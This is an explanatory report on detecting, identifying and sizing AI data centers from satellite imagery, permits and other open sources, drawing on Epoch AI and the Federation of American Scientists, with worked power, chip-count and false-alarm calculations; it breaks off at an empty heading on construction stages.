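# Detecting data-center construction and operation by satellite and open-source intelligence

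## What a large data center reveals to an outside observer

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a free public database of these sites, counts several buildings as one data center when they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run chips specialised for AI. The largest data centers have the electrical capacity of a mid-sized city. Some owners disclose very little about their sites, but outsiders can still learn a good deal from satellite images, building permits, utility filings, trade records and local newspapers. This kind of research, which uses only information that anyone can lawfully obtain or buy, is called open-source intelligence.

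### Why computing at this scale shows

Nearly all the electricity a computer chip draws turns into heat, because the chip does no mechanical work and only a tiny amount of energy leaves through the cables as signals. A hall whose chips draw 100 megawatts (MW) must therefore release about 100 MW of heat for as long as they run.

All data centers must remove heat, but AI data centers pack their chips much closer together. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard rack of 72 Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chip) is a little over 2 metres tall, covers about half a square metre of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in a data center without AI commonly draws 10 kilowatts. Blown air cannot carry away the heat from an AI rack, so operators run liquid through metal plates on the chips, transfer the heat to water, and pump the water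 to machines that release the heat outdoors. Common machines include air-cooled chillers, which draw outside air across refrigerant coils, and cooling towers, which evaporate some of the water. Both have rows of fans on top that are visible to satellites.

The power equipment is also visible. Electricity usually arrives through a substation, a fenced yard of transformers and steel frames, and rows of diesel generators stand beside the halls in case the supply fails. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation to distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory.

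Not every large data center has the external cooling equipment that analysts rely on most. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes a site in Indiana with 1,037 MW of computing equipment, the second-largest AI data center Epoch AI knows of. It has no external cooling plant because Amazon cools many of its buildings directly with air, so analysts track its roofs, generators and cleared land instead. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as racks grow denser.

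### Units of power and computing

IT power is the electricity, in megawatts, that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other building loads. Peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE, is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence for a particular site.

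These quantities are easy to confuse, and the resulting error can be large. A securities filing by SpaceX describes the first cluster at Colossus 2, its data center in Memphis, as having about 210 MW of "compute power". In *Colossus 2*, Epoch AI interprets that as the power of the servers alone and records 239 MW of IT power, which also includes network switches and other supporting equipment. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the same machines would need a supply of about 335 MW. All three figures are correct, but someone comparing one company's 210 MW with another's 335 MW would mistake a difference in definition for a difference in size. The figures are also capacities, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

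For computing, the common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e): the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each. Getting from megawatts to chips takes one division:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

One of the eight halls at Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that OpenAI uses, has 103 MW of IT power. An Nvidia B200 chip draws about 1.2 kW. Epoch AI multiplies this by a server overhead of 1.53, for the processors and links that share a server with the GPUs, and an IT overhead of 1.14, for the equipment between servers. Each chip therefore needs 2.09 kW, and the hall can power about 49,000 of them. Each B200 matches roughly 2.5 H100s, so the total is about 123,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives about 50,000 chips and 127,000 H100e.

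An analyst can estimate a site's computing capacity from its power only by knowing which chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that 170 MW of IT power supports an estimated 81,000 H100e at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. A Meta site in South Carolina supports 147,000 H100e with 129 MW, more than twice as many per megawatt. This difference is not visible from above.

### From ten megawatts to a gigawatt

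By the same calculation, 10 MW can power about 4,800 B200 chips, 100 MW about 48,000, and 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) about 480,000. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for construction, land and utility works. At that rate, 10 MW costs about $400 million and 100 MW about $4 billion.

Real sites have values close to these. The table uses the Abilene entry, Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* and *Meta Aiken*, and the chip counts in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

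| Site | IT power | AI chips | H100e | Estimated cost | Land clearing to last building in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI QTS Atlanta, Georgia | 17 MW | 12,448 | 11,000 | $0.7 billion | No clearing: part of a shared building |
| Meta Aiken, South Carolina | 129 MW | about 58,000 | 147,000 | $4.9 billion | May 2024 to November 2026 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | about 400,000 | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion | May 2024 to November 2026 |

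Epoch AI's cost estimates are almost exactly IT power multiplied by the fixed rate, so they cannot be used to check the power estimate independently. They may still be a better guide to cost than a company's announcement. In August 2024, Meta presented Aiken as an investment of more than $800 million, a sixth of Epoch AI's figure.

Visibility increases unevenly along this scale. The Atlanta cluster occupies part of a shared building in the city, and Epoch AI found no significant change to the exterior between the cluster's start in early 2025 and July 2026. The cluster came to light when *Business Insider* reported on documents showing that a county development authority had approved $700 million of AI equipment. At Aiken, by contrast, bulldozers were clearing the ground more than two months before Meta announced anything.

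Epoch AI measured the Abilene site at 3.5 square kilometres, of which the main buildings take up about a tenth. An observer sees the whole campus, including its energy and cooling equipment. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. But land area is a poor guide to power. Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, has 340 MW of IT power according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and occupies 0.39 square kilometres, giving it nearly four times as much power per unit of land as Abilene.

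A large data center takes long enough to build that outside observers can follow its construction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of total facility power, based partly on projected dates. Colossus 2 has since shown that a pace near the fast end is possible. Land clearing began in February 2025, and the site had 239 MW of IT power by October and 946 MW by the following June. Epoch AI now lists it as the largest in the world at 1,246 MW. Most builders are slower, and *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell alone in most American markets and a national average of four years for the power supply. Applications for power can therefore exist well before work begins on the site.

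### The instruments

Most of the images used in this field are electro-optical, meaning that the satellite records reflected visible and near-infrared sunlight. The detail they show depends on resolution, the length of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image.

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10-metre resolution. Epoch AI expects a new low-resolution image of a site about every three days, weather permitting. That gives about 160 opportunities to observe the Abilene site over the 16 months from first clearing to first operation. One Abilene hall covers about 45,000 square metres, or 450 pixels, which is enough to show the land being cleared, the building appearing and the roof going on. A large cooling-tower fan, like the 5.5-metre ones at a Google site in Omaha, is smaller than a single pixel.

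At 50 cm resolution, the same fan is 11 pixels across. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* takes 50 cm as the coarsest resolution at which an analyst can pick out the typical parts of a site, such as generators and substations. Counting the 24 small fans on each air-cooled chiller at Abilene takes images of 30 cm or better. Analysts use fan counts to estimate cooling capacity and, from that, power. Companies such as Airbus, Vantor and Planet Labs sell commercial images for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a recent high-resolution image of one site costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Imaging a district of 1,000 square kilometres once would cost at least $15,000, so it makes sense to search with free images and buy sharp ones only for places already under suspicion. Google Earth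 offers sharp images free, but the user cannot choose the date.

Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that surfaces emit, by day or night. The American Landsat satellites provide free thermal images at a resolution of about 100 metres, so an Abilene hall takes up four or five pixels. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that SatVu launched in March 2026, reaches 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that is sharp enough to show heat from individual buildings and equipment, but leaves testing this to future research. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses and records their echoes, so it works in darkness and through cloud. This is useful in rainy countries, where cloud may block optical images for weeks. Free Sentinel-1 radar images have pixels of about 10 metres, and commercial operators sell radar images sharper than a metre. Radar shows shapes and metal structures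 but does not measure temperature.

Some observers photograph data centers from the air. Epoch AI used drone pictures to confirm that the first building at Aiken was running. The pictures showed fans spinning on eight of its nine groups of coolers.

### Who is watching

Epoch AI publishes its estimates for the public, researchers, policymakers and investors. Its database covers 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power, perhaps half of the world's AI computing. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, does similar work for paying clients. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) released some of the firm's proprietary data in an article on Colossus 2. SynMax, also a commercial tracker, reports following 138 data center projects with weekly imagery. Customers of both companies want to know what competitors are building and how much electricity it will take.

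The Federation of American Scientists has studied nuclear sites using public imagery, and it uses imagery of data centers to check claims about them. In April 2025, the builder Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier showed that the foundations were still unfinished. The federation would like imagery to be used in the same way to verify future international agreements on AI.

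Journalists help mostly by finding sites. *The New York Times*, for example, first alerted Epoch AI to a group of Amazon sites in Mississippi. Residents and environmental groups have the most direct stake and sometimes the best view. Photographs taken from a commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, although the available permits had covered only 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines.

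Intelligence agencies presumably watch data centers too, using satellites and informants unavailable to other observers, but their findings are not public. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only a hope that the United States secretly keeps a credible estimate of Chinese computing capacity.

### Five questions that need separate answers

Finding a data center can mean detection (noticing that something is there), identification (establishing that it is an AI data center), or attribution (establishing who owns or uses it). Questions about its size and activity come between identification and attribution. An observer can be sure of the answer to one question while guessing at the next.

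Huawei's Horinger site shows that an outside observer can learn different facts about a data center at very different times. The site was easy to detect because land clearing began in three zones at once in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Its purpose became clear only once there were buildings to examine, when two of the zones gained the cooling capacity that AI work needs and the third did not. The first building was counted as running only from June 2025, when a satellite image showed coloured streaks over some of its cooling-tower fans, a sign that they were spinning. Estimates of the site's size were still changing in November 2026, when Epoch AI cut its figure for power from 184 to 170 MW and its figure for computing capacity from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e.

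Outside observers can estimate a large data center's power capacity, but its actual power consumption is much harder to determine, and satellite images can't show the chips inside a finished hall. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses imagery together with permits and company statements, and puts about 80% of its estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, whose argument from late 2024 the Federation of American Scientists discusses, held that imagery does little to reveal how many chips a building holds, of what type, or how much power they consume. They were right about the number and type of chips but too pessimistic about power, at least about capacity.

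Observers often identify who is behind a data center last, and they may have to revise the answer. In October 2026, Epoch AI changed the listed chip owner of one site in Inner Mongolia from the operator VNET to ByteDance and marked the new entry "speculative". Even when the owner is known, it may not be clear who benefits. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the chips at Colossus 1, but in May 2026 its competitor Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of the site's computing capacity. A change of tenant doesn't alter how the building looks, but Epoch AI could record this one because the deal was public.

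## Finding a site nobody has announced

An analyst can look for an unknown data center by following a lead, such as a news report, a permit or a shipment, to a particular district and examining pictures of it. An analyst can also search pictures of a wide area without a lead. Epoch AI relies mainly on leads.

A satellite picture of Ajman from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards, some white storage units and an unrelated housing development. Five months later, Khazna announced that it was building a 100 MW data center there. The Federation of American Scientists could pick out the yards afterwards because it knew the location. In May 2024, someone looking through pictures of the whole country would have had no particular reason to stop at them.

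### Following a cue

Epoch AI starts by reading company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other organisations' databases. It also reuses a catalogue of GPU clusters it had compiled earlier, which already included Stargate Abilene. It learned of another Texas site, Crusoe's Goodnight data center, from a report by the data provider Aterio.

Leads like these often give only a city or county, so the researchers have to search satellite images by eye. After *The New York Times* drew their attention to Amazon's sites in Mississippi, they read that some of those sites were in Madison County. They scanned much of the county in Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they found buildings that could be data centers. The buildings matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

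The comparison identified the buildings as data centers and attributed them to Amazon. It worked because Amazon uses much the same design for each building. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also uses standard building designs and campus layouts to confirm sites in aerial images. The method is weaker for a company's first site or a new design because the analyst has nothing to compare it with.

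When pictures alone don't locate a site, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for more text, and often finds an exact address in a permit. The researchers then use the address to search the pictures again.

Some sites are found by accident. While looking for one of the sites that make up Prometheus, Meta's data center in the New Albany Business Park in Ohio, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites that were new to them. Analysts can expect more finds like this because many new data centers stand close together near power lines and fibre networks. Searching around a known site is therefore better than searching at random, but this method will keep finding sites in the regions that are already best documented.

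A public filing for a planned data center can be hard to find because it may not name the company behind the project. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes this problem in the United States. Cleanview tracks more than 10,000 planned power projects, whose developers have to join public queues that anyone can download. Data centers have no such queue, and their developers often operate through obscure holding companies for as long as they can, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. Someone who searches a county's filings for "Meta" will miss a Wildcat application until another document connects the two names.

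Cleanview's list is several times longer than Epoch AI's, but the two have different criteria for inclusion. Epoch AI adds a planned site only when construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion. A list of plans includes many projects where construction has not started, so there is nothing to see in satellite images.

Ready-made directories offer another starting point. The Federation of American Scientists lists Data Center Map, Baxtel and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's Open Source Data Center Atlas, but warns that their completeness and accuracy vary. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* shows how to clean up such a list. The researchers converted each address in a vendor's records into coordinates, overlaid the points on building outlines from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map, kept the buildings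 that contained a point, and checked pictures of them by hand. Each step could still introduce errors. An address may be out of date or belong to a different building on the same campus, and a new data center may not yet appear in the maps or pictures.

The main weakness of cue-led discovery is that it depends on somebody else having noticed something. Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any news story, rumour or database. This gap will probably close with time for ordinary commercial sites, but it is more serious for covert data centers, because their owners are trying to keep the cues from appearing.

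### Searching a wide area

A search without cues usually begins with change detection, in which software compares images of the same ground taken on different dates and flags the places that look different. Construction suits this method because it turns fields or woodland into bare earth and then roofs.

The simplest version uses a vegetation index, NDVI, which the software calculates for every pixel from the brightness of near-infrared and red light:

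NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

Living leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly and absorb red light, so dense vegetation scores much higher than bare soil or concrete on a vegetation index that compares the two. Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, applied the index to free Sentinel-2 images and controlled for the season so that winter fields would not be mistaken for construction sites. Nineteen sites showed a detectable break in the index from construction between 2020 and 2025. Fourteen lost substantial vegetation, with a median drop of 0.35 in the index, and the loss was confined to the site's footprint.

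These are strong signals in free images, but Janosov already knew where the data centers were. The test shows that construction produces a visible change, but not how many farms, quarries and housing estates produce the same one. A vegetation index is also less useful in a desert like the one around Ajman, where there was little vegetation before construction.

More elaborate detectors came out of SMART, a program of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. IARPA asked contractors to find heavy construction over large regions and long periods. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage system.

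In the first stage, the software combines all of a satellite's images from one year into a single image by taking the median value of each pixel, which removes most passing clouds. A neural network then scores every 10-metre pixel by how likely it is that construction is under way there. The software keeps pixels whose highest score is above 0.375, joins them into outlines, and discards those smaller than 7,200 square metres or larger than 8 square kilometres. In the second stage, another network examines the remaining candidates at 2-metre resolution, decides whether each is in site preparation or active construction, and rejects those with weak scores.

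Large data centers fit within the size limits. One hall at Abilene covers about 45,000 square metres, six times the minimum, and the whole campus of 3.5 square kilometres is well below the maximum. But Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 239 MW of IT power in eight months, so a search that uses one combined picture per year might flag a site like it only after the chips were running. Monthly pictures would reveal sites sooner, but each would combine fewer images, so clouds would spoil more of them.

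BlackSky, a satellite company, built another detector for the same program. In *Smartflow*, McVicar, Avant and colleagues (2025) trained it to follow a sequence of ten pictures and to distinguish large industrial and commercial construction from houses, sports fields and roads. They showed correct outlines of sites in Jacksonville, Florida, and Christchurch, New Zealand, including sites where workers were still clearing the land. These examples are selected successes, so they don't show how often the detector fails. McVicar and colleagues said they would release accuracy figures only if the program releases its annotated data.

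Both systems detect heavy construction in general, so a car factory or parcel warehouse that they correctly flag is a false alarm for someone looking for data centers.

Tools of this kind are also becoming easier to use. Via Satellite's *Planet is Building an Agentic Geospatial AI Query* (2026) describes a system, then in private testing, that searches Planet's archive in response to plain-English questions, such as where new construction is appearing in Florida. One of Planet's examples is data center construction in the United States. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a webinar open to the press, covered the same use of imagery for a public audience. More people will therefore be able to run these searches, but they will still have to check the results.

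### How accurate the detectors are

Two quantities matter here. Recall is the share of real sites that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Researchers often combine them into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) tested detectors on fracking wells and reached an F1 of 0.92 with pictures of 30 cm resolution. The score was still 0.90 with free Sentinel-2 pictures, whose pixels are more than 30 times as wide. Recall on the Sentinel-2 pictures was 0.88, which together with the F1 implies a precision of about 0.92. Coarse pictures may therefore be good enough when the target leaves a large and distinctive shape on the ground, as a well pad does. But at 10-metre resolution a data center is a pale rectangle, like many other buildings.

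*Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped solar farms and onshore wind turbines worldwide from high-resolution imagery. It shows that searching the whole planet by machine is practical for objects that look much the same everywhere. The project still needed a second model to remove false detections, and the paper describes the labour of filtering them as non-trivial.

*Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (Kashyap and Wasu, 2026) tested simple methods that recognised built-up land with about 95% accuracy but were only about 83% accurate at detecting whether a pair of images showed a change. A wide-area search depends on the second, harder task. A specialised system should do better, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a construction alarm will be as accurate as a land-cover map.

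Joshua Clymer tested a classifier on data centers in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier identified every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The paper concludes that satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 MW, but acknowledges that this threshold rests on a single analysis. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might start to fail anywhere in that range. By Clymer's figures, a 10 MW facility can fit into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of the smallest outline that GeoWATCH keeps. A search that began with GeoWATCH could therefore discard such a building before it reached a classifier, unless the builders had cleared a lot of land around it.

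*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, is more pessimistic. It argues that the data centers that matter for a treaty may not be detectable with high reliability, and that inspectors should track chips instead. Its reasons include that AI chips are not physically very distinctive and that about 500 existing data centers have more than 10 MW of capacity.

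Part of this disagreement is about what "detect" means. Clymer's result concerns recall. The classifier recognises a large data center when given a picture that contains one. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for it, so an analyst can't tell from their evidence how the classifier would perform on pictures of an entire country. Even a classifier that recognised data centers perfectly would also return the ones that have nothing to do with AI.

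Another approach automates what Epoch AI did by eye in Madison County. A neural network turns each patch of the Earth's surface into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that patches that look alike get similar lists. An analyst can then take the embedding of a known data center and search for the closest matches elsewhere. *Earth Embeddings* (Stewart, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes products that supply ready-made embeddings, so the analyst doesn't have to download and process the imagery.

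Stewart and colleagues also discuss conditions that limit performance. One is pooling, in which the software condenses many pixels into one summary. This could be a serious problem for data centers, since a row of chillers may barely change the summary of a large patch. Another is transfer between regions. Most known AI data centers are American, so a search for places that resemble them may do worse in countries where builders arrange or enclose the equipment differently.

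### A worked example of false alarms

Suppose an analyst searches a country of 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of South Korea, for one secret data center. The analyst divides the country into tiles of one square kilometre and runs a detector on each. The detector always flags the tile with the data center and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. These numbers are invented, and they describe a very good detector.

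The number of false alarms is 99,999 × 0.001, or about 100. The analyst receives 101 flagged tiles, of which one is right, so any given flag has about a 1% chance of being the data center. The general formula is

chance that a flag is right = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of tiles that contain a data center. Here r is 1, f is 0.001 and p is 0.00001. Because p is so small, the false-alarm rate matters far more than recall. The table shows what happens when only the false-alarm rate changes.

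| False-alarm rate per tile | False alarms in 100,000 tiles | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| 17 in 100 | about 17,000 | 0.006% |
| 1 in 100 | about 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 50% |

The top row shows what the 83% accuracy of Kashyap and Wasu's methods would mean if the methods were wrong equally often about changed and unchanged ground.

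A detector may be workable even if each flag has only a 1% chance of being right. If a new high-resolution image of each flagged tile cost $300, checking all 101 would cost about $30,000, while imaging the whole country at $15 per square kilometre would cost $1.5 million. The detector would have ruled out 99.9% of the ground, and a trained person could dismiss many of the remaining tiles at a glance.

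The same detector would raise some 149,000 false alarms across the world's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land. In a 2023 count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim put the number of data centers above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Even if the detector found every one of them, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. An analyst who wants to catch construction early also has to repeat the search every month or so. Some false alarms will recur and need no second check, but new warehouses and quarries will keep causing new ones.

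It is also hard to show that a detector is as good as the bottom row of the table. To be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, a researcher would have to run it on about 300,000 tiles without data centers and see no false alarms. Those tiles would have to resemble the ones in the real search, because a detector that raises no false alarms in American suburbs may still raise them on the Central Asian steppe.

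A cue reduces false alarms by narrowing the search area. Madison County covers roughly 2,000 square kilometres, so the detector from the example would raise about two false alarms there instead of 100. A vague newspaper report can therefore help more than a better algorithm. Even a weak cue that an analyst would never trust by itself, such as a rumour about a province, can cut the number of tiles by a factor of ten or more.

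The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite imagery poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic and new imagery is harder to obtain than old. It describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual at present", since a detector would need large amounts of training imagery and would have to tell data centers apart from other industrial sites. That slightly understates progress on the individual components, given that construction detectors exist and Clymer's classifier did well on large sites. But the description seems right for the complete search, which would start with images of a whole country and produce a short list of probable data centers. A trial over a large region would change this assessment if the researchers reported both the sites they missed and the false alarms they had to check.

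### What open trackers miss

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Its figure in November 2025 was 15%, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

To estimate how much it has not found, Epoch AI needs a total that doesn't depend on finding buildings. It gets one from its Chip Sales database:

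coverage = computing capacity at the sites in the database ÷ computing capacity of all deployed AI chips

The numerator is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites. The denominator starts from chip sales, which are easier to count than data centers because few companies make the chips. Errors in either affect the result, which is one reason to take the wide interval seriously.

If the database covers 46% of computing capacity, about 1.2 units of capacity lie outside it for every unit inside. At the ends of the interval, the ratio is 2.3 or less than 0.3. The sites in the database account for 15.7 GW. If the uncovered chips need as much power for the same computing, they account for about 18 GW, with an interval of roughly 4 to 37 GW. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the database leaves out many older sites, and older chips tend to need more power for the same work.

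The rise from 15% to 46% is still large. The world's stock of chips grew over the same 13 months, so the capacity in the database must have more than tripled to raise the share that far. The database covered just over a dozen sites when it opened in November 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 on 4 August 2026, and the count had reached 96 by late November. During this time, Epoch AI slightly changed its definition of the total, from computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered to capacity that was deployed. The new definition excludes chips waiting in a warehouse, which might account for part of the increase, but most of it surely comes from researchers adding sites.

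Much of the 54% missing from Epoch AI's data is probably not hidden. With some exceptions, Epoch AI leaves out sites that began operating before 2024, however well known they are, although their chips still count in the total. A site can be missing because it fails the criteria for inclusion, because Epoch AI chose to research others first, or because no one outside knows that it exists. The percentage doesn't separate these cases, so 46% is not the chance that Epoch AI would notice any given data center.

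Small sites are under-represented, partly because Epoch AI mostly ranks its candidates by computing capacity. This makes sense because each candidate takes time to research, and a 50 MW site adds a twentieth as much capacity to the database as a 1 GW site. Reporters are also less likely to write about small sites, and a small cluster may occupy part of an existing building, as xAI's does in Atlanta. Epoch AI acknowledges that sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. If they held all of the 18 GW in the estimate above, there would have to be more than 180 of them.

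The database also leans towards the United States. When it held 96 sites, 36 were in five states, according to Epoch AI: 14 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Some of this imbalance is real, because the United States has the most large AI data centers. The rest arises because cues are easier to find there. American local governments typically put their permits online, where Epoch AI can search them, and other countries may have no equivalent. Epoch AI tries to compensate by accepting smaller sites abroad than in the United States. This helps with sites that someone has already reported, but it can't produce a cue in a country where nobody publishes permits and the press doesn't write about construction.

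### Limits on access to images

Satellites already take enough pictures to keep a close watch on most places. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* describes the work of Igor Morić of Princeton University, who calculates that the world's commercial satellites together could photograph every spot on Earth every few hours. Planet's fleet of about 200 satellites photographs much of the Earth daily. Vantor's ten satellites take sharper pictures and can return to a high-priority location 15 times a day, but someone first has to choose that location, so the best images are most useful to an analyst who already has some idea where to look.

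The Federation of American Scientists regards cloud as a significant barrier in rainy regions, even when satellites pass overhead often. Suppose a satellite passes ten times in a month and cloud covers the site on 80% of passes. If cloud cover on each pass were independent, the analyst would get no clear image in about one month in nine, or one in three at 90% cloud. The real odds are worse because cloudy days come in runs, and a rainy season might hide a site for months. Radar can fill some of these gaps, but a detector trained on optical images must be retrained to work on radar images.

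Cost limits how often a search can use sharp imagery. Repeating the $1.5 million survey of the example country every month would cost $18 million a year, not including analysis of the images. Archive images are easier to get than new ones, but they are much more useful for reconstructing the history of a known site than for discovering one under construction.

Satellite companies can also refuse to sell images or delay their release. During the 2026 war with Iran, Planet announced that it would hold back images of parts of the Middle East for 14 days. *Scientific American* notes that private satellite companies have no obligation to release their images promptly and can choose who gets them. These restrictions may have serious consequences for reporting. *The New York Times*, for example, used satellite images to confirm that an American strike had hit an Iranian elementary school.

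A two-week delay matters little for data centers, because construction takes many months. A year-long refusal would matter more, especially if several companies joined in. The free Sentinel-2 images come from a European public program, so an American company's decision would not remove them. However, they are too coarse to confirm that a new building is a data center.

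## Recognising a data center and following its construction

To tell a finished data center from a parcel warehouse, an analyst needs a picture sharp enough to show the equipment around the building and on its roof.

### Three features that count together

The halls that hold the computers are usually the largest buildings on the site. The Federation of American Scientists describes their roofs as flat or gently sloping, and often white or pale to reflect sunlight. Many warehouses and factories have the same kind of roof, so the edges of the building are a better guide. At a data center, machinery takes up much of the space along the edges. A building with only trucks and loading bays there is probably a warehouse.

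Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. The cooling units are rectangular with fans on top, though in some images the fans appear only as dark holes. Cooling towers stand in blocks, and each has a few large fans that are distinct at 50 cm resolution. Air-cooled chillers look more like shipping containers with a grid of small fans on top, and in images coarser than 30 cm they look like plain boxes.

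Even experienced analysts confuse the types of cooling equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers. It noticed the mistake because the resulting power estimate, 1.5 GW, was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Backup generators are thin, pale boxes in an evenly spaced row beside the hall, and may have exhaust stacks on top. They are visible in satellite images at 50 cm resolution, and the Federation of American Scientists distinguishes them from cooling units by their lack of fans. Some sites also have gas turbines for their main power supply. These are larger than the backup generators and all face the same way. Their exhaust stacks look circular from above, with square grey air filters next to them.

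An American substation looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. The boxes are transformers, which change the voltage, and thin steel frames stand over them. The frames can be hard to see at 50 cm resolution, but their shadows on the slab are often visible. In sharper images, an analyst may also be able to follow power lines and pylons to the substation. A switchyard, which routes power without changing its voltage, looks much the same but generally has no transformers.

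Each of these features is weak evidence alone, since hospitals keep backup generators, cold stores need cooling, and a large factory may have its own substation. All three together are much stronger evidence, though not as strong as if they were independent, because a plant that uses a lot of electricity, such as a semiconductor factory, is likely to have all of them. Repetition helps distinguish a data center from such plants, since a data center usually has many identical cooling units and generators along the length of a hall.

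Neither Epoch AI nor the federation gives an error rate for this test, so it is unclear how often it fails. Their agreement on the features is also weaker support than it seems, because the analyst who wrote the federation's study had worked on Epoch AI's database. The study's descriptions come mainly from American sites, so they may fit sites in other countries less well.

The three features also do little to distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones, which need cooling, generators and substations too. To tell them apart, an analyst has to assess whether the site has enough cooling for AI work or find a document that names the equipment. Epoch AI used the cooling test to exclude one of the three zones at Huawei's Horinger site.

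### Misleading cases

Substations are often indoors outside the United States. Epoch AI finds that in China a rectangular building often covers the substation, and that the cables coming out of the building reveal its purpose. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, builders may put substations indoors to control the temperature, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Builders also do this to reduce noise or to use compact gas-insulated switchgear. An analyst who expects an open yard of transformers could wrongly reject a site in the Gulf because one of the three features seems to be missing. If the cables run underground, there may be no visible cables to identify the building either.

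Cooling equipment can be hard to see too. Water-cooled chillers are generally indoors, although their cooling towers are outside. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, but Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. At such a site, the analyst has to rely on the generators, the substation and the building's resemblance to known Amazon data centers.

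An image can show that a substation is close to a data center, but it often takes a utility's records to show that the two are connected. A nearby substation may have nothing to do with the data center, and one that looks like part of the neighbourhood's supply may help power it. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, three substations stand around the main building. The small one to the northeast was there before xAI arrived, but the local utility later stated that the data center was drawing some of its power from it.

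Small data centers are the hardest to identify. The Federation of American Scientists focuses its study on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may share an existing building, as xAI's Atlanta cluster does. Some smaller sites still have visible chillers, including the study's examples from Chicago and from Slough, near London. But a few chillers on a city building could equally serve offices or a hospital, so the three-feature test is much less useful for small sites than for large campuses.

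### Eight stages of construction

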